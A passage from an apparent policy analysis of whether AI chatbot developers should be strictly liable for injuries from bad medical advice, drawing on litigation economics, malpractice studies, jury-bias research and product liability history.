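If each case costs $100,000 to bring, the lawyer would refuse two of the claims under negligence but take them under strict liability. The $1 million claim is sound, and the claimant lacked only evidence of what the company did wrong. The $5 million claim, with a 10 percent chance of proving causation, is weak but not frivolous. The lawyer would refuse the $200,000 claim under both rules. Strict liability also makes cases cheaper to bring because nobody has to search the company's files for evidence of carelessness, so lawyers would take more claims, both sound and weak.

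The suits so far fit this pattern of large injuries. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old and two for adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. It worked with a large trial firm and a firm that specialises in suing social media companies. Tech Justice Law calls itself an advocacy organisation as well as a litigation group, so it may take cases that a lawyer interested only in the fee would refuse.

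A large number of suits does not prove that there are too many. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that plaintiffs ignore the defendant's legal costs, which tends to produce too much litigation. But plaintiffs also ignore the benefit to other people when the threat of suits makes companies more careful. Miceli (2008) found no general relationship between what a suit is worth to the plaintiff and what it is worth to society, so there can be too many suits or too few under either strict liability or negligence.

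### Why a company might pay for a weak claim

The lawyer's calculation includes only money from winning. But a company might also pay to settle a nuisance-value suit, and economists have tried to work out when.

Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, imagined a plaintiff with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs him $25. He would never go to trial, because that would cost another $100 and his expected award is only $10. The defendant knows this, but he would owe the full $1,000 by default if he ignored the suit, and defending it would cost him $200. If the plaintiff asks for $180, paying is the cheapest choice. In this model, a weak suit is profitable whenever filing costs less than defending, unless the loser has to pay the winner's costs.

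The number of weak suits depends heavily on how cheaply a defendant can get rid of them. A motion to dismiss is relatively inexpensive, but Rosenberg and Shavell noted that a skilled plaintiff can draft a complaint that survives one, forcing the defendant to gather evidence. A no-fault statute would make such a complaint easier to draft. The user in the medication case would only have to allege that the chatbot told him to stop the drug, that he did, and that he was hurt as a result.

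Later work weakened the assumption that a defendant must pay or lose by default. Bebchuk's *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* showed that a defendant may pay because it cannot tell whether the plaintiff would really go to trial. His *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996) added that the two sides spend money on a case gradually, which can make a threat to sue credible even when the whole case would lose the plaintiff money.

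In an invented example, a plaintiff expects $70,000 from a trial that would cost each side $100,000, in two stages of $50,000. He would lose $30,000 by suing and going through the whole trial. But once he has paid for the first stage, he would continue, because spending another $50,000 brings him $70,000. At that point, the rest of the trial is worth $20,000 to him and would cost the defendant $120,000 in damages and fees. If they split the difference, they settle for $70,000. Since the plaintiff can spend $50,000 to reach that settlement, his threat to begin is also credible, and the defendant does better to settle at once.

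Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) objected in *Advantage Defendant* that this result depends heavily on how Bebchuk assumed the two sides bargain. When they take turns making offers, a plaintiff with a losing case gains nothing by spending money on it. So the theory shows that weak suits can be profitable, but not how often they are. In *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, Bebchuk and Klement (2009) reviewed the explanations for such suits, including the contingency fee. A client whose lawyer has agreed to bear the cost of a trial has little reason to back down beforehand.

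A company that expects many suits has reasons to refuse to settle. Rosenberg and Shavell gave the example of a defendant facing 1,000 nuisance suits based on the same facts. It spends $20,000 once to prepare those facts and $50 on each case, for an average of $70 per case. No plaintiff can extract more than about $70, so many will not bother to file. The defendant might also fight early claims to gain a reputation for toughness, which may be one reason OpenAI took Mark Walters's defamation suit to judgment.

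Strict liability could make the shared defence less useful. Under negligence, many users' cases raise the same question of how carefully the company trained and tested its model, so the company can prepare one answer for all of them. Causation differs for each person and requires their medical records and often a neurologist. If only causation is in dispute, the company is left with the part of its defence that is hardest to reuse. It would still save money on common questions, such as how the model produces its answers.

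### What closed malpractice claims show

Medical malpractice provides better evidence than theory does, because doctors can judge from the files whether a claim was sound. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had trained physicians review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The reviewers found no injury in 3 percent of the claims. In another 37 percent, they found no medical error behind the injury or bad outcome.

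Insurers or juries paid 73 percent of the claims that involved an error and 28 percent of those that did not. Payments averaged about $522,000 for claims with an error and $313,000 for claims without one. Unpaid claims with an error were more common than paid claims without one, at 16 percent and 10 percent of all claims. Claims without an error accounted for 13 to 16 percent of the total money spent, so screening out all of them would have saved no more than that.

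Studdert and colleagues looked for signs that lawyers were taking weak cases in the hope of a payout. Such lawyers should prefer severe injuries and cases where it is hard to tell whether there was an error. But the injuries in claims without error were no more severe than in the others, and in more than half of the claims without error the reviewers saw little or no evidence of a mistake. Patients probably filed these claims because they and their lawyers often cannot find out what happened until they sue. In an interview for Harvard Risk Management Foundation's *Legal Report Rational Court Results for Med mal*, Studdert said his team tried not to call these claims frivolous. A chatbot user starts with more information than a patient because he can show a lawyer the whole conversation on the first day.

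The figures have some weaknesses. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have biased them, and two reviewers reading the same file agreed only moderately well on whether there had been an error. The sample also contained many severe injuries and many doctors from teaching hospitals. In the sample, 56 percent of claims ended in payment, whereas the U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics found that most malpractice claims closed without payment. Studdert and colleagues also summarise earlier, generally weaker studies, in which 40 to 80 percent of claims were judged to lack merit and 16 to 59 percent of those received money.

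The 37 percent figure does not apply directly to a no-fault rule. Malpractice law requires negligence, so a patient injured by careful treatment has no claim. If hospitals were strictly liable for the injuries they cause, that patient would have a valid claim, but a patient whose bad outcome was caused by illness still would not. The reviewers did not separate these two groups. The study does show that a fault-based system with professional lawyers rejects most unsound claims, but defending a claim that involved no error cost about $55,000 on average, in 2004 dollars.

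Studdert and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of them in Utah and Colorado, which found that the great majority of patients injured by medical negligence never sue. Some never learn that anyone made a mistake, and others have losses too small to interest a lawyer. The malpractice evidence gives little support to the assumption, common in warnings about a flood of suits, that everyone with a grievance will sue.

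### A range for chatbots

Nobody has measured how often chatbot advice injures people, so any forecast has to start from the number of users and rely on a series of guesses. The plaintiffs' petition to the San Francisco Superior Court cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and puts 67.7 million of them in the United States. Those numbers are over a year old but good enough for a rough calculation about anti-seizure drugs.

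Suppose that one in 200 American ChatGPT users takes such a drug, and that one in 50 of those, or about 6,800 people, asks ChatGPT during the year about stopping it. Suppose also that 10 percent of them, or 680 people, would have a serious seizure that year whatever ChatGPT answered. Finally, suppose that ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to one in 20 of the people who ask, or 340 people, and that 68 of those have a seizure only because they followed it.

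By the end of the year, 748 people have had a seizure after asking the chatbot, and its answers caused 68 of those seizures. The logs would screen out most of the weak cases, because 646 of these people received a sound answer and no sensible lawyer would take their cases. The other 102 received a dangerous answer, but 34 of them would have had a seizure anyway.

| Invented figures for one year | If only people given a dangerous answer might sue | If anyone who asked and had a seizure might sue |
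|---|---|---|
| Possible claimants | 102 | 748 |
| Injured by the answer | 68 | 68 |
| Share without merit under strict liability | 33% | 91% |
| Suits if 2% of them sue | 2 | 15 |
| Suits if 20% of them sue | 20 | 150 |

The estimate ranges from two to 150 suits a year for the same number of real injuries. Almost all of the difference comes from who decides to sue. The share of suits without merit depends mostly on whether someone reads the chat log before filing.

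The 34 coincidences among the 102 are a harder problem, because their logs look just like those of the people the chatbot hurt. A civil jury must decide whether the answer more likely than not caused the seizure. If the only evidence is that the answer caused two thirds of such seizures, all 102 claimants should win, and the developer pays for 34 injuries it did not cause. If the dangerous answer had caused only 17 extra seizures instead of 68, the share would fall to one third, and all 51 claimants should lose, including the 17 the chatbot injured. Evidence about the individual, such as how soon the seizure followed the last dose, can help distinguish the two groups, but with tens of millions of users, many people's illnesses will always happen to get worse after a conversation.

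Very few suits have been filed relative to the number of users. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts before filing four more in October 2026. Those sixteen are not the total, but they amount to about one for every four million weekly US users, and most of them concern suicide or delusion. Only a few suits, such as those brought by Bowen Wan's parents and by Scott Winters, are about medical advice.

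These numbers may reflect timing more than injuries. The lawyer Hayden Miller points out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) that federal courts consolidated 64 opioid cases in 2017 and that more than 3,000 followed. The federal group of social media addiction cases began in 2022 and had reached 2,634 by April 2026. Both grew to that size without a no-fault statute. The comparison is imperfect, because states, towns and tribes brought many of the opioid cases over costs to the public. Still, mass litigation tends to grow quickly once lawyers know which legal theory works, and they would know this from the day a no-fault statute took effect.

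A legislator could reasonably plan for tens of medical-advice suits a year against a large developer at first, and allow for thousands if the early plaintiffs do well. The higher figure is a possibility based on other industries, and nothing in the chatbot suits filed so far points to it.

### Filing without a lawyer

All of this assumes that the injured person sues through a lawyer. Someone who files without one keeps the whole award. For that person, a 5 percent chance of $200,000 is worth $10,000, and filing in federal court costs $405. The difficulty of writing a complaint used to stop such people, but a chatbot can now write one for them in minutes.

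Self-represented filing has risen steeply since chatbots became common. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits and organised mass litigation. For two decades, about 11 percent of cases had a party without a lawyer, but the share rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. There were about 23,000 such cases a year on average up to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the number of cases with lawyers has fallen 3 percent since 2019, while the number of self-represented cases has risen 62 percent.

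Whether AI caused the rise is in dispute. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises them for relying on detection software and neglecting the economy. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes a similar point about the economy in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, noting that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But that rise was much smaller and slower than the recent one. The recent rise also appeared in all but six states, which makes a local explanation unlikely.

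The evidence on injury suits is mixed. Shah and Levy grouped case types by how often people handled them without a lawyer before ChatGPT. The increase was concentrated in types such as civil rights and foreclosure, while the group that includes product liability changed little. Before 2022, only about 4 percent of product liability cases involved someone without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by 5.2 percentage points across all torts, which also include car accidents and assaults. People seem more willing than before to sue alone over an injury, but not yet over a defective product.

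A no-fault rule might change that, because the dispute would be about what the chatbot wrote and what happened next rather than technical questions of design. Shah and Levy found the largest increases in cases where the main task is to set out the facts clearly.

In civil rights and certain statutory cases, Cohen-Sasson compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others filed in the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered. The two groups of plaintiffs did not differ significantly in how often they won. Many recent cases are still open, so these rates may change. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time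 between 1998 and 2017.

The man with epilepsy would face the same difficulty if he sued alone, because he would still need a neurologist to testify about causation, which a chatbot cannot do. His chance of winning would be well below the 5 percent a lawyer might have given him.

Defendants have to respond even to suits that lose. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describes mortgage companies' lawyers dealing with complaints full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take no less time to resolve than before and contain more activity. By mid-2025, the number of filings and orders per court in the first six months of such cases was more than two and a half times what it had been. Most states charge less than the federal courts to file a suit, but California, where most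 chatbot injury suits are pending, charges about as much. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection.

The contingency fee therefore still filters expensive, well-prepared cases but has less effect on the total number of suits. The cost of filing has fallen and the cost of defending has not, which in Rosenberg and Shavell's terms is when weak suits pay. But a plaintiff who cannot afford an expert poses little threat, and a company facing thousands of similar claims would have strong reason to refuse to settle.

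### When weak suits remove a useful feature

Weak suits can also defeat the purpose of strict liability. In the earlier worked example, a strictly liable developer spent $25 million a year on the filter and the research and paid $10 million for the ten remaining injuries. If the feature that answers medical questions brings in $50 million a year, it makes a profit of $15 million. Adding 200 meritless suits that cost $150,000 each to defend or settle would raise total costs by $30 million, to $65 million, and the developer would withdraw the feature.

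If users value the feature at $300 million a year, losing it is a much larger loss than anything at stake in the suits. After subtracting the cost of the safeguards, injuries and meritless suits, the feature was still worth $235 million a year to everyone together. The developer ignores most of that value because it collects only $50 million.

The assumed cost per suit is plausible. Studdert and colleagues put the average cost of a malpractice claim at about $42,000 when it ended out of court and $113,000 when it went to trial, and prices have risen by roughly 70 percent since then. The assumed number of suits is much less certain. The feature stops being profitable at 100 meritless suits a year, or ten for every injury the chatbot caused. If all ten injured people sued and 37 percent of claims lacked merit, there would be about six meritless suits, which together would cost less than $1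 million. The ten-to-one ratio appears in the right-hand column of the table above, where people sue without anyone checking whether the chatbot gave them a bad answer.

The result also depends on the cost of each suit and on how many suits strict liability adds. If a shared defence halved the cost of each suit, 200 of them would cost $15 million and the developer would just break even. Some of the suits would also be brought under negligence. If all 200 were brought under negligence, the developer would spend $20 million on the filter and $30 million on the suits, and would again just break even. A critic of strict liability should therefore count only the additional suits that rule would cause.

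Stone and Miceli (2013), in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*, ask whether frivolous suits might sometimes do good by leading companies to cut back on risky activities. That could happen under negligence, which can leave careful companies doing too much of a risky activity. The argument is weak under strict liability, because the company already pays for the injuries it causes and any further cost pushes it to do too little of the activity.

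## Checking whether juries favour individuals over large companies

The cost of weak suits also depends on how juries decide them. If jurors often award money to people whose seizures had nothing to do with the chatbot's answer, lawyers will take more of those cases and companies will pay more to settle them.

Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy about libel suits over chatbot output, worried that jurors might side with an injured individual against a large corporation and find even the best possible design unreasonable because it still let some false statements through. The company could call experts to explain that some errors are unavoidable, but the plaintiff would call experts too, and Volokh doubted that lay jurors could tell strong expert evidence from weak. He thought new entrants would be hurt most. OpenAI could afford good lawyers, insurance and an occasional lost verdict,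 while a start-up might be unable to get liability insurance.

Volokh also replied that critics have said the same about design-defect suits in many other industries, and that the law has generally allowed those suits anyway, on the theory that innovation should not come at the expense of the people it injures. Makers of driverless cars, for example, have no immunity. This explains why the law tolerates the risk of a biased jury, but not how large the risk is. The evidence on that differs depending on whether one measures who wins or how much they win.

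### Who wins

Injured people lose most product cases that reach a jury. In *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, Cohen (2009) estimated results from a national sample of state courts. Plaintiffs won 51.3 percent of all injury trials before juries, but only 20.7 percent of product liability trials that did not involve asbestos. They won 22.7 percent of medical malpractice trials, which resemble the medication case in having a sympathetic patient and opposing medical experts.

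Low win rates for plaintiffs do not prove that jurors are neutral, because few cases reach a jury. Only about 4 percent of the tort cases in Cohen's survey ended in a trial. *Nuclear Fizzle*, a defence of the civil jury by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, reports that juries resolved at most 1.79 percent of state tort cases in 2021. The parties settle most of the others based on what they expect a jury would do. If everyone knew that jurors favoured injured people, companies would settle the claims they expected to lose because of that bias, and would go to trial only against claims weak enough to fail anyway. Plaintiffs could then lose most trials despite the bias.

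Asking judges about the cases their juries decided avoids this problem. For their book *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel surveyed the judges who had presided over some 4,000 civil jury trials. *Runaway Judges?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2000) reports that the judges would have reached the same result as the jury in 78 percent of those trials. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury sided with the plaintiff about as often as with the defendant. The survey relies on judges' own accounts of what they would have done, but each judge had heard the same evidence as the jury.

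In a 1992 article, Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg compared actual verdicts in federal courts. In product liability trials, plaintiffs won 28 percent of the time before juries and 48 percent before judges. Judges and juries hear different cases, so this gap doesn't show that judges are kinder to plaintiffs. Either side can usually insist on a jury, so a judge decides only when both sides agree to go without one. A plaintiff with a terrible injury and weak evidence will probably want a jury, and such choices alone would lower plaintiffs' win rate before juries.

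State court figures weakly suggest the opposite. In Cohen's survey, product plaintiffs won 15.8 percent of trials before judges, slightly less than before juries, but there were only 19 judge trials. In Helland and Tabarrok's much larger sample of 59,304 injury trials from all 50 states between 1988 and 1996, plaintiffs won 57 percent of jury trials and 68 percent of judge trials. Yet a product claim reduced a plaintiff's chances more before a judge than before a jury. If jurors had a strong and general tendency to find against companies, these comparisons would probably be more consistent.

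The evidence of bias in who wins is strongest for severe injuries. In the RAND study *Deep Pockets, Empty Pockets*, Chin and Peterson (1985) examined over 9,000 civil jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979. After adjusting for the type of suit, the injury and the other parties, they found that corporations were significantly more likely than other defendants to lose when plaintiffs claimed very severe injuries. They cautioned that the evidence against corporations may have been stronger in ways their data did not record. Lawyers working for a contingency fee prefer cases with severe injuries, so the chatbot suits that reach a jury are likely to involve them.

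### Whether jurors react to wealth or to business

Experiments can hold the evidence constant. In early experiments, students read about the same accident and were harsher when the defendant was "the Jones Corporation" than when it was "Mr. Jones". Because a corporation differs from an individual in more than wealth, these results don't prove that jurors are harsher on richer defendants, though many people took them as proof.

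*Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (MacCoun, 1996) separated the effect of a defendant's wealth from the effect of being a corporation. MacCoun gave 256 people from the jury pool in Ventura County, California, six written injury cases each. In one, a customer slips on spilled yogurt and hits his head. Some jurors read that the owner ran a single small shop himself, others that he was a rich man with five shops, and others that a corporation owned the same five shops. MacCoun also varied how clearly the defendant was at fault. Jurors gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it, and he combined the two into a score from 1 (certainly not liable) to 14 (certainly liable).

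| What jurors read | Average liability rating |
|---|---|
| Poor individual | 8.90 |
| Wealthy individual | 8.99 |
| Corporation | 9.59 |
| Ambiguous fault, all defendants | 6.97 |
| Clear fault, all defendants | 11.34 |

The defendant's wealth made almost no difference to the liability rating. Being a corporation raised the rating by 0.6 points, while stronger evidence of fault raised it by more than 4. Jurors also awarded larger damages against the corporation, but their awards did not differ between the rich and poor individuals. They thought the corporation was somewhat richer than the wealthy man, despite reading the same facts about both. Adjusting for this perceived difference in wealth removed the corporate effect on liability. MacCoun still doubted that wealth explained the effect, because jurors saw a much bigger gap in wealth between the two individuals and treated them alike.

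In his second experiment, 209 jurors considered the case of a worker who fell ill after landscaping a property. When the defendant was developing the land for personal use, jurors awarded an average of $142,052 against a corporation and $85,000 against a wealthy individual, counting verdicts for the defendant as zero. When the purpose was commercial, jurors treated the wealthy individual no better than the corporation. So jurors seem to expect more of anyone in business. They might treat an AI company more harshly than a friend who gave the same advice, but not necessarily more harshly than a pharmacist.

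The jurors also did not award extra money to punish the corporation. The worker had asked for $193,000, and only 6.8 percent of the awards exceeded that. More than half the jurors thought he was asking for too much. MacCoun concluded that jurors were more likely to be lenient toward individuals than to inflate awards against companies. He also questioned whether the difference counts as bias, since negligence law lets a jury ask what a reasonable corporation would have done.

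These jurors read short summaries and did not deliberate. Discussion often weakens individual jurors' biases, but can sometimes strengthen them. Interviews with real jurors help fill that gap. Lofquist and Hans (1991), in *Behind Closed Doors*, identified every civil case with a business party at one state court over a year and interviewed 269 jurors from 36 of those cases. The jurors were generally sceptical of plaintiffs. They often checked medical and repair bills line by line so that nobody received more than they seemed to deserve. Some worried about what large awards would cost people who buy insurance. A 1992 article by the same researchers found no sign that jurors treated defendants more harshly because they were wealthy.

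People may give a flattering account of themselves. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a handbook chapter, warns that jurors are bad at telling whether a discussion affected their verdict, particularly when the judge had told them to ignore the subject. In a poll that MacCoun cites, 35 percent of former civil jurors thought that others on their jury had considered the defendant's ability to pay, but none of them reported doing so themselves.

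Attitudes may also have changed since the 1990s. Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 adults eligible for jury service in five federal court districts, including the one that covers San Francisco. Younger people were less hostile to lawsuits against large companies financed by outside investors, so they were presumably less sympathetic to the companies. But the best statistical model, which included age and other factors, explained only about 17 percent of the differences in opinion, and respondents gave views on lawsuits rather than verdicts on evidence. In MacCoun's second experiment, age, income and politics did not predict what jurors decided.

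### How much they award

The evidence that juries treat companies more harshly is more consistent for the size of awards. Chin and Peterson found that, after adjusting for injuries and losses, corporations paid damages one third larger than individuals did. Governments paid even more, which fits poorly with the idea that jurors dislike the profit motive.

Helland and Tabarrok asked whether judges would have awarded less. Winning plaintiffs received an average of $696,149 from juries and $218,629 from judges. Most of the gap came from the mix of cases. Product liability and medical malpractice cases, which tend to produce large awards, made up 12 percent of the jury trials but only 3 percent of the judge trials. They estimated that juries would have awarded an average of about $328,000 in the judges' cases, about 50 percent more than the judges did. In the juries' own cases, they estimated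 that juries awarded about a third more than judges would have. Both estimates depend on how well the statistics captured the seriousness of each case.

Local poverty accounts for most of the remaining difference. Juries awarded more in poorer counties, while judges awarded slightly less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the poverty rate added about $22,900 to a jury's award, when the median jury award was about $75,000. A chatbot company has users in every county, so a plaintiff's lawyer with a choice of courts may be able to seek a larger award by suing in a poorer county.

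Punitive damages are an exception. Eisenberg and Wells analysed thousands of trials over ten years and found that judges and juries set punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation. In bodily injury cases, judges awarded them more often than juries did.

Plaintiffs rarely win product cases, but those who do tend to receive large awards. In Cohen's survey, the median award to a successful plaintiff was $500,000 in non-asbestos product cases, against $24,000 for all tort trials. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* reports that in the 75 largest counties, the median award in product trials was at least five times higher in 2005 than in 1992, while the median across all civil jury trials fell by 40 percent. Part of the rise may reflect which cases lawyers could still afford to bring, since an expensive product suit is worth bringing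 only if the injury is severe.

### The McDonald's coffee case

People who think juries are out of control often cite *Liebeck v. McDonald's*. In 1992, Stella Liebeck, who was 79, bought a cup of coffee at a drive-through in Albuquerque. She was a passenger in a parked car, holding the cup between her knees to take off the lid, when the coffee spilled. She suffered third-degree burns and needed skin grafts. She asked McDonald's for about $20,000, and the company offered $800.

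Her lawyer argued that the coffee was a defective product because it was so hot. He said that McDonald's served it at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit, whereas people generally drink coffee at home at 135 to 140 (Holmes, 1995). The jury also learned that McDonald's had received about 700 earlier reports of burns over ten years. In 1994 the jury set her compensation at $200,000, then reduced it by 20 percent to $160,000 because she was partly at fault. It added $2.7 million in punitive damages, roughly two days of the company's coffee sales. The judge cut the punitive damages to $480,000, for a total of $640,000, and the two sides then settled for an undisclosed amount.

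These jurors held a badly burned woman in her late seventies partly responsible for her own injury. They would probably have been just as willing to reduce an award to a man who ignored a warning to check his chatbot's answers. The award was large almost entirely because of punitive damages, which depended on what McDonald's had known and done. If a developer had logs of hundreds of earlier wrong answers about seizure drugs and changed nothing, it would face similar evidence under any rule that allowed punitive damages.

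### Why a few verdicts matter so much

*Corporate Verdicts Go Thermonuclear* (2023), a report by the communications consultancy Marathon Strategies, counts 882 "nuclear" verdicts (usually defined as awards above $10 million) against companies between 2009 and 2022. They totalled $169 billion, and 23 of them exceeded $1 billion. These are the amounts juries awarded, before judges or appeal courts reduced or reversed any of them, and those changes can be large. Shanley and Peterson's *Posttrial Adjustments to Jury Awards* (1987) found that defendants in the places it studied paid an average of 71 percent of what the jury had awarded, and that the largest awards generally shrank most.

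Recent figures show the same divide between typical and extreme results. Risk & Insurance's *Federal Lawsuit Damages Hit Record Highs* (2025), using data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, reports that the average federal jury award rose from $4.3 million in 2019 to $16.2 million in 2024, with no comparable growth in judges' awards. But the median award was only about 12 percent higher in 2020–2024 than in the five years before. Suits between companies, especially over patents, contributed much of the money. The average award in federal product liability cases fell by 85 percent between the two periods. For bodily injury, Insurance Insider US's *US bodily injury verdict top 50 awards double in five years* puts the median of the 50 largest verdicts at $98.2 million, up from $49.7 million in 2019. These verdicts are not typical, but they may be the ones a company's directors have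 read about.

Settlements depend on the verdicts a company fears, which may be much larger than the average verdict. In an invented example, a developer has a 90 percent chance of winning a suit, an 8 percent chance of losing $2 million and a 2 percent chance of losing $150 million. Its expected loss is $3.16 million, and 95 percent of that comes from the $150 million verdict. The plaintiff's lawyer can therefore ask for $3 million to settle a case that the developer will probably win. If the developer knew that a court would cut a $150 million award to $30 million, its expected loss would drop to $760,000.

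A start-up with $20 million in assets cannot lose $150 million, so the same suit has an expected cost of only $560,000. But it has a 2 percent chance of putting the start-up out of business, and ten such suits would raise that chance to about 18 percent. Investors or insurers might refuse to take that risk. Volokh's concern about new entrants is therefore plausible even if juries are fair in nearly every case. Appel and Silverman, who represent business interests, add that a huge verdict can do serious damage even if a court later throws it out, because it affects the price and availability of insurance.

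### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The case could influence thousands of similar suits in the state. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the jury never considered the product liability claims because the judge had already dismissed them. She reasoned that social media platforms are services, and that people use them in too many different ways for the usual tests of defective design to work. She thought negligence was flexible enough to deal with the new technology.

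Another jury the same month found Meta liable for misleading users and failing to protect children from exploitation. Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* quotes Hilary Robinson, a professor of law and sociology, who was surprised that Meta had let a jury decide instead of settling. "Juries are sympathetic to human suffering. Period," she said. More trials may follow, since in April a federal judge in California appeared sceptical of Meta's attempt to defeat claims by state attorneys general without a trial, according to Law360's *Product Liability* (2026).

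The verdict in *K.G.M.* shows that an individual can beat two of the world's largest companies under a rule that requires proof of carelessness, though not whether the jurors followed the evidence or their sympathies. Keeping the negligence rule would therefore not protect AI companies from verdicts of this kind. But the plaintiffs in these cases had advantages that the man with epilepsy would lack. Their cases involved harm to children from features that the companies had built to hold their attention, while his involves one wrong answer to an adult.

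### What strict liability would change

In a negligence trial, the jury judges the company's choices. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who are lawyers at a firm that defends companies, imagine a trial over harmful advice from an AI system. The plaintiff's lawyers show the jury internal debates about design and early drafts of safety warnings, and argue that the company put speed ahead of safety even though it knew people would trust the system. In a second imagined case, the company had built safeguards but turned them off by default because they discouraged new users. Ulmer and colleagues expect jurors to judge such choices with hindsight.

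Under strict liability for harm, most of this evidence would be irrelevant to whether the company has to pay, so the judge could exclude it and jurors would have less to be angry about. Volokh's fear that jurors would condemn even the best possible design would no longer apply, but only because the company would have to pay for injuries from that design too. A rule limited to design defects would make the evidence relevant again, since the jury would have to decide whether the company should have built something else. A claim for punitive damages would do the same, unless the court heard it separately after the jury had decided compensation.

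Jurors would still have to decide causation, and sympathy can affect that too. In MacCoun's first experiment, jurors given the same facts rated a corporation as more likely than a wealthy individual to have caused the injury (3.30 against 3.04 on a five-point scale). They did not rate the corporation as significantly more careless. The difference in causation ratings is small and comes from a single experiment, but the results suggest that removing the question of carelessness might leave much of the bias in place.

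In the lawyer's earlier calculation for the weak claim, neutral jurors would find causation 10 percent of the time and carelessness 25 percent of the time. The plaintiff therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of winning under negligence and a 10 percent chance under strict liability. If sympathy makes jurors 50 percent more likely to decide each question in his favour, his chances rise to 5.6 percent and 15 percent respectively. Sympathy more than doubles his chance under negligence because it affects two questions, but it adds more percentage points under strict liability. On a $5 million claim, it costs the company an average of about $156,000 extra under negligence and $250,000 extra under strict liability.

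Under no-fault liability, jurors would mostly hear neurologists disagreeing about why a man had a seizure, rather than computer scientists disagreeing about how the company should have trained its model. Courts have long experience with medical testimony of this kind, but jurors may still find it hard to weigh, particularly when the chat log would look the same whether the chatbot's answer caused the seizure or the seizure was a coincidence.

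Strict liability still leaves jurors to decide the size of the award, where the evidence that they treat large companies more harshly is most consistent. The jurors Lofquist and Hans interviewed complained that judges and lawyers had given them too little guidance on how to set the amount. A statute could require clearer instructions on damages whichever liability rule it adopted.

MacCoun's jurors judged shopkeepers and landowners, so it is hard to guess how they would have decided a case about a chatbot. They might hold a company whose product answers like a doctor to a doctor's standard, or they might blame a man who trusted a program over his own doctor. A legislature could commission a test before it votes. Researchers could give mock juries the medication case, with the same wrong answer coming from a pharmacist, a pharmacy chain or an AI company. They could ask half the juries about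 carelessness and causation, and the other half about causation alone.

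## Comparing with what product liability did to safety, prices and innovation

Starting in the 1960s, American courts made manufacturers pay for some injuries without proof of carelessness, and economists have since studied what happened to accidents, prices and research. Nobody has done a similar study of chatbots, so legislators have to judge how far the findings on aircraft, implants and vaccines apply to a cheap service that gives advice.

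### From contract to strict liability, and part of the way back

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English case that American courts followed, an injured coach driver lost because the man responsible for maintaining the coach had a contract with the Postmaster General, not with the driver. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when it let a driver sue a carmaker for carelessness even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

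The California Supreme Court went further in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a home workshop tool threw a piece of wood at a man's head. It held the maker liable for selling a defective tool, whether or not the maker had been careless. Two years later the American Law Institute put a similar rule into section 402A of its second Restatement. Some courts extended it much further. In 1982, for example, New Jersey's highest court held companies liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known about it.

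That expansion did not last. New Jersey narrowed its ruling within two years, and the 1998 Restatement adopted the risk-utility test for designs. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) calls the label "strict" misleading and points to a large literature that finds little difference between liability for design defects and liability for fault.

American product liability is therefore an imperfect test of a true no-fault rule. It mostly doesn't cover injuries that no known design would have prevented, such as the 20 a year that remained after the filter in the worked example. Studies of product liability measure a smaller change in the law than a no-fault statute would make, so they probably understate both its incentive and its cost.

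### The insurance crisis of the 1980s

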